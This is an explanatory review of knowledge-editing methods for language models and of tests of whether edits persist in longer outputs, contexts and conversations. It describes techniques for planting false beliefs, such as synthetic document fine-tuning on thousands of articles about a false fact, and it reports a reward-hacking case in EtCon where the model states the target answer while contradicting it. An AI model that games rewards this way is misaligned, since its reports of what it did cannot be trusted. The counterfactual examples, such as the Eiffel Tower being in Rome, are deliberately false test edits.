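# Persistence of knowledge edits across long documents and multi-turn conversations

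## What a knowledge edit is and what it means for one to persist

A large language model stores facts learned during training in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text. Some of those facts were wrong from the start, and others become outdated, for example when a country elects a new president. Retraining the whole model to correct one fact is far too expensive. Knowledge editing, which many papers call model editing, attempts to change a single fact cheaply without changing the rest of the model's knowledge.

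In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. An edit swaps the object and keeps the other two:

$$(s, r, o) \rightarrow (s, r, o^*)$$

*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) uses an example that we will use throughout: moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The subject is the Eiffel Tower, the relation is "is located in", the edit target is Rome, and the original answer is Paris. Test edits are usually false on purpose, like this one. If the model already gave the new answer a fairly high score, almost any editor would appear to work, so Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 edits whose new answers start out with low scores compared to the true ones.

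A second definition, from *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), is based on inputs and outputs. The edited model must give the new answer anywhere in the editing scope, meaning the edited question and its rephrasings, and must respond to unrelated inputs as the unedited model would have. This is a little too simple for facts that follow from the edit, since "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" should now get the answer Italy. The definition also sets no limit on input length, so a question about the tower's location is still in scope after forty pages on French ironwork, and an editor that handles only the bare question does not meet the definition.

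### How the editors work

Locate-then-edit methods start from a hypothesis about where a fact sits. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements. They blurred the subject's name with random noise so that the model lost the fact, then restored single internal states to see which of them brought the answer back. Besides the expected effect just before the answer, a strong one turned up at the last token of the subject's name, mostly in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. So they treat one feed-forward matrix $W$ as a key-value store. The key $k$ is the vector that the layer computes at the end of "Eiffel Tower", and the product $Wk$ is the value, which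 later layers turn into an answer. Their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), writes one new pair $(k_*, v_*)$ into the store:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarizes the keys that the layer produces on a sample of Wikipedia text. The product $\hat W k_*$ is exactly $v_*$, and of all the matrices that map $k_*$ to $v_*$, $\hat W$ disturbs the other stored pairs least in the least-squares sense. To find $v_*$, the editor searches for a vector that makes the model produce "Rome" when substituted for the layer's output, with a penalty for changing the model's continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a".

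The key deserves a closer look, because it depends on whatever text comes before the name. Meng and colleagues average it over 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports 20 openings for its runs of ROME, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Now take some other key $k$, say the one that "Eiffel Tower" produces on page nine of a travel guide. By the same formula, the edit shifts the layer's output by

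$$(\hat W - W)\,k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 when $k$ equals $k_*$, and it can shrink toward 0 as the two keys move apart. ROME's arithmetic therefore allows an edit to act at full strength after a short prompt and at partial strength after a long one. Only experiments can show whether real keys move that far apart.

One successor, MEMIT (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*), spreads the change over several layers and edits many facts at once. Yao and colleagues found it robust on the edited facts up to 1,000 edits, with some loss on unrelated facts. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) describes another successor, AlphaEdit, which restricts the update to a null space, roughly the directions that the model's existing knowledge doesn't use.

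Hypernetwork editors learn how to edit. The simpler alternative, fine-tuning for a few steps on a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", tends to overfit when there is only one example. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), Mitchell, Lin and colleagues train small auxiliary networks, called MEND, to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a better update. A gradient for a $d \times d$ matrix has $d^2$ entries, and $d$ is around 10,000 in some models, so using the whole gradient as a network's input is impractical. For a single token, however, the gradient is a rank-one matrix $\delta u^{\top}$, where $u$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ the gradient at its output. MEND takes those two vectors as input, returns altered versions $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$, and sets the new weights to $W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\tilde u^{\top}$, with a learned step size $\alpha$. Its training loss rewards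 the edit target on a rephrased question and penalizes any change on an unrelated input. MEND therefore learns which inputs an edit should affect from the examples in its training set, and if those are short questions, it isn't trained on long ones. *PropMEND* (2025) attributes a major limitation of MEND to the structure of these losses. *HiEdit* (2026) still relies on the rank-one form of the gradient.

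The team behind MEND then tried leaving the model's weights alone. Their SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) present in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, wraps the model in a store of edits, a scope classifier and a second, smaller "counterfactual" model. For each new input $x$, the classifier estimates the probability that $x$ falls within the scope of each stored edit. Call the highest of these probabilities $\beta$ and the edit it belongs to $z$. Then

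$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases} f_{base}(x) & \beta < 0.5\\ h(z, x) & \beta \ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the counterfactual model, which reads the edit and the input joined together. Everything hangs on that threshold. In the version the team mainly uses, the classifier compresses the whole input into one vector of fixed length and measures its distance from the edit's vector. A long preamble goes into the same vector as the question, so it could plausibly push a relevant input below 0.5, and then the unedited model answers "Paris". Stores of this kind are still in use: LightEdit, from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), pairs a selector with in-context decoding and changes no parameters.

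In-context editing needs no second model and states the new fact in the prompt. The simplest version puts "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" above the question. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests this on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and finds that the new answer was more likely than the old one in 99.7 percent of cases. The edit also affected neighboring subjects, whose answers should not have changed. For these, the true answer was more likely than the new one only 37.9 percent of the time. The paper's own method, IKE, places 32 worked examples before the new fact. Some copy a new fact, some apply one to a reworded question, and some keep an unrelated answer unchanged. These examples raised the neighborhood figure to 77.0 percent, close to ROME's 78.5. The model computes $P(y \mid x, f, C)$, where $f$ is the new fact and $C$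 the examples, so both must be in the context whenever someone asks the question.

The last kind of edit trains the model further, on far more text than one sentence. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and news items as if the new fact were true, and the target model then trains on them much as it did on its original data. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses 40,000 such documents for one fact. Like ROME, SDF edits the weights and puts nothing about the tower in the prompt, but no one has to decide beforehand which layer should hold the fact.

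### The four short tests

Researchers judge all these editors by much the same measurements. Efficacy, or reliability, checks the edited question itself. Generalization uses a rewording, and locality (also called specificity) an unrelated fact that should not have changed. Portability covers what follows from the edit; *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, gives the example of an edited US president, after which the question of the president's party should get a new answer too. For the Eiffel Tower the tests might run like this:

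| Test | Prompt | Correct continuation after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Rome |
| Generalization | To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to the city of | Rome |
| Locality | The Louvre is in the city of | Paris |
| Portability | The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | Italy |

Every prompt fits on one line and every answer is a single word. Rosati and colleagues describe the standard measures as reading "the next few tokens after a short prompt". CounterFact's efficacy score is even less demanding. It counts an edit as successful whenever the new answer is more probable than the original, or $P[o^*] > P[o]$. Suppose an edit changes Paris to Rome, and the edited model gives Rome 3 percent, Paris 2 percent and some third word 40 percent. The edit passes, though the model would write neither city. Unedited GPT-2 XL passes in 22.2 percent of cases.

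Editing methods also leave little room for improvement on the short tests. On GPT-J and zsRE, a set of factual questions that editing papers commonly use, Yao and colleagues measured a reliability of 99.2 percent for ROME, 98.2 for MEND, 90.2 for SERAC and nearly 100 for IKE. Scores were much lower for portability, which is measured with questions one reasoning step away from the edit. ROME managed 50.9 percent and IKE 55.4. Even a one-line prompt can therefore show that an edit is little more than a memorized phrase, but it cannot show whether the edit still holds in the tenth paragraph of a long text.

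Some early work looked at longer text. Meng and colleagues had edited models write freely, scored the results by word statistics, and asked 15 volunteers to compare text from a model edited with ROME to text from one edited by constrained fine-tuning. The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to rate the ROME text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent. This compares the two editors but doesn't measure how often "Paris" came back. Rosati and colleagues report that the word statistics generally do not correlate well with human ratings.

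Test results also depend on how the tester obtains the answer. In free generation, as in ordinary use, the model writes a token, adds it to its input, and continues from there. Under teacher forcing, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes, the tester joins the question to the correct answer, runs the model once over the whole string, and reads off its prediction at each position. The model's own mistakes therefore never enter its input. For example, one edit in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes Horacio Coppola the answer to a question about Grete Stern's husband. Suppose each name is one token and the edited model gets the first name wrong. Teacher forcing still supplies "Horacio" before the model predicts the next token, so "Coppola" is easy to guess and the answer gets half marks. Yang and colleagues report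 that the customary procedure also gives the question without any context and cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, so the test ignores anything the model would have written afterwards. They name teacher forcing and this cutting as the largest sources of inflated scores.

### Where length comes in

An edit persists if the model keeps using the edit target when its output, the preceding text or the conversation grows longer. Reversion means that the model gives the original answer again after the edit had succeeded on a short question. The earlier success matters because a model that never said "Rome" cannot revert to "Paris", and an experiment that counts failed edits as lost ones will overstate the effect of length. Some papers use "persistence" to mean that an edit survives later edits, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) track in *ForgetBench*, or later fine-tuning, which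 Cheng and colleagues study. These are different properties because the model itself changes after the edit.

The long text may be the model's own output. Rosati and colleagues take a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and have it write one article about the tower, with its city, country and architect, and another about the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands. The model can revert to Paris at many points in an article, such as when it describes the country, the nearby landmarks or the history. Each sentence also becomes part of the context for the next, so an early mention of Rome may help keep later sentences consistent with the edit, while an early slip may lead to others. A long text can also show factual drift, which a one-word answer cannot. For example, the model may put the tower in Rome as instructed but also give it a new architect.

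Another way to test persistence is to keep the answer short and lengthen the text before the question. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, point out that the usual prompts are very short compared with the amount of text that current models can read. They put the subject's Wikipedia profile before the question, with the original answer removed, and in a harder version they add an unrelated subject's profile before that one. Removing the original answer is sensible, because a model that gave it might otherwise only be repeating what it had just read.

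A multi-turn conversation is also a long text, but unlike a pasted article, it includes the model's own earlier answers and messages from a user. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 play a user who approaches the edited fact through related topics without giving away the new answer. Other users object to the answer directly. If the edit fails after ten turns, the cause could be the number of tokens, the related facts that came up, or pressure from the user. An experiment has to vary these separately to show that length is the cause.

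Finally, the changed fact may be far back in the context, separated from the question by a lot of text. This can happen only if the fact appears in the context as text. An in-context edit does, and the model has to attend to it across everything that came later, so an experimenter can set the distance at a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. The same is true of stored facts once a retriever has fetched them. SERAC's counterfactual model reads the edit joined to the input, so if the input is a long document that ends in a question, the whole document can lie between the edit and the question.

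A weight edit has no such distance to set. ROME alters one matrix, which the model applies at every token it reads or writes. A long context can still make the edit fail by shifting the key or supplying text that favors Paris. With an in-context edit, the parameters still encode Paris, and the prompt has to outweigh them.

One recent method falls between the two. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tunes a model once, on synthetic documents that each open with their fact inside a special tag, so that it treats whatever the tag contains as something it learned in pretraining. The trained models come close to a separate SDF run for each fact on some evaluations and fall short on others. The weights store this general response to the tag, but the fact itself is still in the prompt and can still be far from the question.

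## Letting the edited model finish its answer

The usual short test gives the model the correct earlier tokens at each step and ignores any output after the expected answer ends. Chatbot users do neither, so the smallest step toward real use is to keep the same short question, let the model continue from its own tokens until it stops, and read the whole answer.

"Rome" is probably a single token, so a longer target better shows the difference between teacher forcing and free generation. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New Delhi, each word is one token, and the edit has only partly worked. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model still predicts "Paris". Teacher forcing then supplies "New", the model predicts "Delhi", and the edit scores one out of two, as in the Horacio Coppola example. In free generation, the model continues from "Paris" with ", France", and the edit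 scores zero.

Under greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable token, teacher forcing can inflate a score only through partial credit of this kind. If the edited model predicts every token of the answer correctly under teacher forcing, it will also write that answer unaided, because each token follows the same text in both cases. A model that scores two out of two will therefore write "New Delhi". But it may continue past the answer and write "New Delhi, on the Champ de Mars in Paris, France", which still gets full marks on any test that cuts the output after two tokens.

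### Where the points go

To measure the gap, Yang and colleagues built a question set called QAEdit for *The Mirage of Model Editing*. It has 19,249 questions from three collections: 11,313 from TriviaQA, 4,326 from SimpleQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The edits install true answers, unlike those in CounterFact. Yang and colleagues edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly, more than 10,000 per model, and started every edit from a fresh copy of the model.

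The six editors tested are ROME, MEMIT, MEND, FT-M, GRACE and WISE. FT-M fine-tunes on the tokens of the answer. GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and stores edits in a codebook of hidden states. WISE stores edits in a side memory, and a router decides when to use it. The realistic test differs from the usual one in four ways: the prompt starts with a line asking the model to answer the question, the model generates freely, it stops at a natural end such as a period or a line break, and GPT-4o-mini judges the answer right or wrong.

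Reliability on QAEdit, averaged over the editors and three models of seven or eight billion parameters, fell from 95.6 to 38.9 percent. It also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6 to 43.8 percent on zsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 percent on CounterFact, so QAEdit's new questions are not the main reason for the drop.

Yang and colleagues then varied the settings separately on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 of the questions. Here are their reliability scores in percent, arranged so that each column makes the test harder:

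| Editor | Usual test | Free generation and judge, cut at target length | With the instruction added | With a natural stop as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 95.4 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 88.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 99.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 70.0 | 48.2 | 10.8 |

The first step removes teacher forcing and partial credit together, and it lowers ROME's score by only 3 points. Yang and colleagues count teacher forcing among the two worst sources of inflation, but for most of these editors it inflates scores only slightly on a bare question. The gap between forced and free scoring widens when the instruction is added (93.0 against 85.1 percent for ROME), but the argument about greedy decoding implies that those roughly 8 points are partial credit for wrong answers.

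The instruction adds "Please answer the question:" to the prompt, with "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. This lowers ROME's score by 17 points. Both columns use the same judge and truncation, so neither explains the drop. GRACE loses nearly all of its score, apparently because the hidden state no longer matches the entry in its codebook.

ROME loses another 23 points when the model is left to stop by itself. Without the instruction the drops are larger, from 100 percent to 20.2 for FT-M and from 95.4 to 47.8 for ROME. Yang and colleagues describe three kinds of text that the models wrote after the target. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name three times in a row. Another correctly named Mary Kom as a member of the Indian parliament's upper house, then wrote about her boxing career. A third answered a question about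 April Fools' Day with April 1st, then wrote that the day ends at noon on April 2nd.

These editors optimize only the tokens of the target, so they don't train the model on what should come next. Llama-3-8b also seems to be the base version, which hasn't been trained to answer a question and then stop, so it might keep generating text after answering a bare question even without an edit. Running the same test on questions that the unedited model gets right would show how much of the extra text comes from editing.

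He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, also chose free generation to avoid exaggerated scores. None of the ten editors they tested did well on reliability, generalization, locality and portability together. They consider WISE suitable only for correcting single tokens, which fits its steep fall in the table.

### Training on the model's own answers

In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to how editors train. An editor raises the probability of the target answer after correct text, but a model in use continues from whatever it has just written. They argue that the new fact is in the parameters, but the model does not reliably use it when generating text and easily reverts to the original answer.

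Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the unedited model writes a short chain of reasoning toward the new answer, and the editor fine-tunes five feed-forward layers on that chain plus the edit target. Let $a_t$ be the next token of this training text and $S_t$ everything before it. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\big[\min\big(r_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big)\big],\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid S_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(a_t\mid S_t)}$$

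where $\pi_{\theta_{old}}$ is the model as it was before the current edit. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, the gradient vanishes once a token is 1.6 times as likely as it was. This limits damage to the rest of the model. It may also explain why the first stage achieves so little alone: on CounterFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reliability was 3.3 percent.

The second stage, consolidation, is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each edited question, and each answer's reward is the sum of four parts: 0.7 for a correct final answer, 0.15 for no extraneous text, 0.1 for reasoning that agrees with the answer, and 0.05 for the right format. Training then makes the answers that score above the average of the eight more likely. In the same CounterFact experiment, consolidation raised reliability from 3.3 to 67.1 percent.

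For the main comparison, Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another in the same model, asked it to reason step by step, and had GPT-4.1 judge the complete output. Reliability on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent, was:

| Method | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4.4 | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| FT-M | 5.6 | 3.2 | 14.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EtCon | 69.4 | 59.6 | 75.1 |

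On reworded QAEdit questions EtCon reached 63.0 percent. Its locality there was 32.3 percent, against 36.2 for the unedited model.

Consolidation also helps other editors if the edited model still works. On QAEdit, it raised FT-M's score from 14.6 to 42.3 percent but left AlphaEdit's at zero. The 1,000 AlphaEdit updates had badly damaged the model. Its accuracy on C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese, had fallen from 79.5 to 23.0 percent, about what guessing would give. Li and colleagues acknowledge that consolidation cannot restore abilities that the edit has destroyed. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where AlphaEdit still scored 18.7 percent on zsRE, consolidation raised the score to 50.4 percent.

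The second stage may do more than "consolidate" a fact that is already there. Li and colleagues point out that the same reinforcement learning raised an unedited model's reliability on zsRE only from 2.8 to 5.2 percent, so the edit has to come first. But reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model sometimes writes. Perhaps the first stage simply makes the target answer common enough to appear among eight attempts, and much of the learning happens in the second. The second stage also takes much more computing time. The first takes about six seconds per edit, while 15 steps of the second take roughly an hour, and the full run has 100 steps on eight high-end GPUs.

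The other editors' low scores don't measure persistence alone either, because after 1,000 edits the later ones have interfered with the earlier ones. When Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, had FT-M cycle repeatedly through all 1,000 zsRE edits instead of finishing each before starting the next, its reliability on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 58.7 to 99.8 percent. The set-ups differ, since FT-M starts at 58.7 percent in that paper and scores 5.6 in the comparison with EtCon, but part of EtCon's lead could well come from FT-M being badly trained.

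EtCon contains a clear case of the original answer coming back. The edit makes the football coach Fernando Santos a citizen of the United States. In a version trained without the reward for consistent reasoning, the model reasons its way to Portugal with no trace of the edit, puts the United States in the answer field, and then adds a correction in parentheses that the country is Portugal. Li and colleagues call this reward hacking, since the model earns the reward for the target answer while contradicting it. Removing the consistency reward lowered reliability on CounterFact from 67.1 to 51.6 percent.

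### Targets of several tokens in diffusion models

A masked diffusion model starts from a row of masks and fills them in over several steps, usually beginning with the positions where it is most confident, rather than writing from left to right. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) adapted MEMIT to two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared them with the left-to-right models LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5.

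The first experiment let the edited models generate outputs of 8, 16 and 32 tokens, with as many denoising steps as tokens. On CounterFact, where almost every target is a single token, LLaDA's efficacy was 82, 86 and 84 percent, compared with 91 percent when the output was only as long as the answer. Dream's stayed between 93 and 95 percent, compared with 97 percent. Efficacy was therefore slightly lower with longer outputs, but it did not decline steadily as their length increased.

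Longer targets were a different matter. Park and Jo took 200 facts for each target length from KAMEL, a collection with many multi-token answers, and measured efficacy in percent:

| Tokens in the target | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | 100 | 97 |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 99 | 88 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 97 | 47 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 95 | 34 |

This happens because the editor trains only on fully masked answers. For "New Delhi", the adapted MEMIT searches for a value vector that makes the model predict both words while both are masked. During generation, the model fills in one word first and must then predict the other from a half-finished answer, which the editor never trained on. Filling in a mask may also shift the representation of the subject, where the edit acts, because every token in a diffusion model attends to every other. An autoregressive model avoids the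 mismatch between training and generation because MEMIT's objective there scores "Delhi" with "New" already in front of it, as it will be during generation.

To check this, Park and Jo kept only the edits after which LLaDA predicted every target token correctly from a fully masked answer, then filled in the correct first token themselves. At least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33 percent of the two-token cases and 53 percent of the four-token cases. Because the revealed token was correct, an earlier mistake by the model cannot explain these errors. In ordinary generation, the model often produces a partly correct word. When the target was "trance", LLaDA wrote "dance" in one case and "trit" in another.

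Training the edit on both fully masked answers and partly filled ones, with randomly chosen tokens revealed, repaired much of the damage. For four-token targets, LLaDA rose from 27 to 73 percent and Dream from 34 to 80 percent. Extra optimization on the fully masked answer alone raised LLaDA only to 39 percent. These results support EtCon's general idea that an edit should be trained on the states that occur during generation, though four tokens is very short compared with a target that is a whole passage.

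Free-form answers remain hard for diffusion language models. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, fit each edit to many partly masked versions of a statement and score at least 97.6 percent on the edited prompts of two benchmarks. On a third, QAEdit, only 32.5 percent of LLaDA's previously wrong answers and 44.6 percent of Dream's became even partly correct.

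### Lost facts and strict judges

Park and Jo count an edit as successful if the target appears anywhere in the output, so "New Delhi, on the Champ de Mars in Paris" would pass if the target were New Delhi. Longer outputs also have more chances to contain a match, which probably helps explain why LLaDA's specificity score rose from 19 to 28 percent when the output grew from the answer's own length to eight tokens. Their steady results at 32 tokens therefore show that the target still appears, but don't rule out that the original answer follows it.

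The judge in *The Mirage of Model Editing* makes the opposite error and can fail an edit that has persisted. Its instructions count repeated answers as incorrect, using an example in which the names of Barack Obama's daughters are given correctly four times in a row. The Röntgen answer fails by this rule, although the edit has persisted. The remark about Mary Kom's boxing isn't a reversion either. An unknown share of the 23 points that ROME loses when the edited model decides where to stop is therefore due to bad style. Yang and colleagues give examples of the three kinds of extra text but no counts, and a verdict of right or wrong doesn't distinguish repetition from a return of the original answer.

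The scoring method also affects how far apart the editors seem. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored newer editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three ways. AlphaEdit got 96.2 percent under teacher forcing, 78.0 for an exact match in free generation, and 84.4 with a language model as judge. RLEdit scored lower with the judge than on exact match, at 58.9 against 72.5 percent. UltraEdit trailed RLEdit by 14 points on exact match but by only 2 with the judge. Even the unedited model scored 45.7 percent under teacher forcing, compared with 18.1 on exact match. Gu and colleagues also distrust the judge, because the targets usually have fewer than five tokens while the outputs being judged can run to 512.

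Researchers have only partly moved to testing with free generation. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats it as a core measure. *KLOD* (2026) keeps teacher forcing for its main scores and adds a free-generation check on 500 CounterFact cases, cutting each answer at the first period or line break. Free-generation tests still mostly score only a sentence or so, and a paragraph needs separate quality measures.

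Some of the lost points are therefore due to partial credit and others to the ban on repetition, but the 17 points that ROME loses to a one-line instruction are a real failure of the edit. How often the original answer came back is unknown, but Gu and colleagues show that it can come back easily. One of their edited models correctly wrote "DC Universe" when it answered freely, but picked the original answer, "New Gods", when a multiple-choice question listed both. Seeing the original answer in a short prompt was enough to bring it back, and any long text about the subject is likely to mention that answer sooner or later.

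## Articles written by edited models

The articles about the Eiffel Tower and the Champ de Mars come from the first systematic test of whether edits persist in longer texts, which Rosati and colleagues called Long-form Evaluation of Model Editing (LEME). Later studies of long outputs have reused all or part of it.

### Two articles for each edit

The edited model writes two articles in separate runs, one about the subject of the edit and one about a closely linked entity. Each prompt names properties that the article must cover, such as "city" or "architect", and the model has to fill in the values. It therefore can't easily avoid the edited fact in the first article. In the second article, about the Champ de Mars, the fact comes up only indirectly, when the model names nearby landmarks and gives their locations.

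The pairs come from Wikidata, a public database that links entities through named properties. For each edit, a query finds the entities linked, in either direction, to both the subject and the original answer, and keeps the one with the most links. The Champ de Mars qualifies because it is linked to both the Eiffel Tower and Paris. For the Philippine politician Ramon Magsaysay, the query returns his son, Ramon Magsaysay Jr. This method produced 3,867 pairs from CounterFact and 3,522 from zSRE.

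Raters score nine statements about each pair of articles, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements cover five measures, three of which correspond to one of the usual short tests:

| Measure | What a high score means | Related short test |
|---|---|---|
| Edit consistency | The subject's article treats the edit as true, and the linked article doesn't contradict it | Efficacy |
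| Factual consistency | Apart from the edit, most old facts are still true | Locality |
| Internal consistency | Neither article contradicts itself or the other | Portability |
| Topicality | Each article stays on its own subject | None |
| Naturalness | Both articles read like human writing | None |

Edit consistency and factual consistency partly conflict. The raters' instructions include the old fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and their example of the lowest mark for factual consistency is an article that puts the tower in "Rome, Italy", even though Italy follows from the edit. For the linked article, the example of a top mark for edit consistency moves the Champ de Mars to Rome, while the example for factual consistency keeps it in Paris. Some of what LEME counts as factual drift is therefore a correct consequence of the edit, and Rosati and colleagues accept that drift can sometimes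 be desirable.

The linked article also has an easier standard to meet. It only has to avoid contradicting the new fact, so an article on the Champ de Mars should not lose marks for never mentioning the tower's city.

### Who rated the articles

The human evaluation in the study is small. Rosati and colleagues took 12 CounterFact edits and obtained three pairs of articles for each, or 36 pairs in total. One pair came from llama2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, without any edit. Another came from the same model after a ROME edit, and the researchers wrote the third themselves as if the edit were true. Eight graduate students in computer science rated the articles in two groups of four. Everyone in a group rated the same nine pairs, so the students rated at most 18 of the 36 pairs.

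The human-written articles got the highest marks. ROME came close to them only on edit consistency, internal consistency and topicality, and it scored below the unedited model on most of the other measures. The human-written articles also help with the scoring problem above. Their writers also had to move the tower to Rome and account for what follows from that, yet they kept more of the old facts than ROME did, so legitimate consequences of the edit can't explain all of ROME's drift.

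The students did not agree very well. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was about 0.3 in the first round. Rosati and colleagues then replaced the surveys from students whose answers agreed poorly with the others' or who gave the middle score throughout, and alpha rose only to 0.348. Dropping raters who disagree tends to raise alpha by itself. Alpha was 0.55 for edit consistency, 0.21 for both factual consistency and naturalness, 0.09 for topicality, and close to zero for internal consistency.

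Rosati and colleagues needed automatic raters to score thousands of articles. They had GPT-4 rate articles for 100 further edits with the same instructions, then trained nine copies of DeBERTaV3, a smaller language model, on the 7,164 resulting ratings, one copy per statement. These raters reached an alpha of 0.45 with the human ratings. A version also trained on half of the human ratings agreed well with people on edit consistency (0.78), moderately on factual consistency (0.45) and poorly on internal consistency (0.12) and naturalness (0.11). The raters used for the main results were trained on all the human ratings, which left none for testing.

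Rosati and colleagues also used a more reliable measure. Annotators read an article next to a single claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889", and marked whether the article supported it, contradicted it or did neither. Agreement between annotators was about 0.65, and a classifier trained on their labels was 85 percent accurate on held-out data. In the classifier's labels, articles written after ROME and MEMIT edits also contradicted more of the old facts than those written after edits with other methods, so the finding of factual drift doesn't depend on the survey alone.

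### What the edits did to the articles

The main experiment compared constrained fine-tuning (FT), MEND, ROME, MEMIT and IKE on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and two versions of Llama 2. Rosati and colleagues drew 100 edits from CounterFact and 100 facts from zSRE, and edited each zSRE fact twice, once toward a false answer and once toward a true one. That gives 300 edits and 600 articles for each editor and model. These are the mean automatic ratings for llama2-7b-chat, with GPT-4 in the last row:

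| Editor | Edit, subject | Edit, linked | Factual, subject | Factual, linked | Agreement between articles | Topicality | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| FT | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
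| MEMIT | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4 with IKE | 5.2 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |

ROME raised edit consistency in the subject's article from 2.2 to 5.4, but the score for the linked article reached only 3.5. Factual consistency in the subject's article fell from 3.5 to 1.9, near the lowest possible score.

A mean of 5.4 could describe articles that all mostly respect the edit, or a mixture of complete successes and complete failures. The standard deviation tells them apart. For ratings between 1 and 7 with mean $m$, it cannot exceed

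$$\sqrt{(7-m)(m-1)}$$

which is 2.65 for a mean of 5.4. ROME's reported value is 2.6. Nearly all the ratings must therefore be close to 1 or 7, which means that roughly three quarters of the articles adopted the edit and most of the rest did not. The ratings of the linked articles are less extreme, with a standard deviation of 2.4 where 2.96 was possible, perhaps because many of those articles say little about the edited fact either way.

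The same calculation for the unedited model suggests that about a fifth of its articles already passed, which the zSRE edits help explain. Llama2-7b-chat already treated the new answer as true in 58 percent of the edits toward a true answer and 24 percent of those toward a false one. CounterFact is a cleaner test because this happened in only 2 percent of its edits. On CounterFact, edit consistency in the subject's article was 1.2 for the unedited model and 5.6 after editing with ROME, while factual consistency fell from 4.0 to 1.4.

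Of the models compared, only GPT-4 was about as consistent with the edit in the linked article as in the subject's own. It received the new fact in its prompt, without worked examples, and Rosati and colleagues reworded the instructions until it refused less often. It scored 6.1 for old facts in the linked article, the highest in the table, but the study has no unedited GPT-4 for comparison, so much of that score may reflect GPT-4's existing knowledge. The automatic raters were also trained on GPT-4's judgments and might favor its style. On CounterFact alone, its edit consistency in the subject's article was 4.5, below ROME's 5.6 on the much smaller model.

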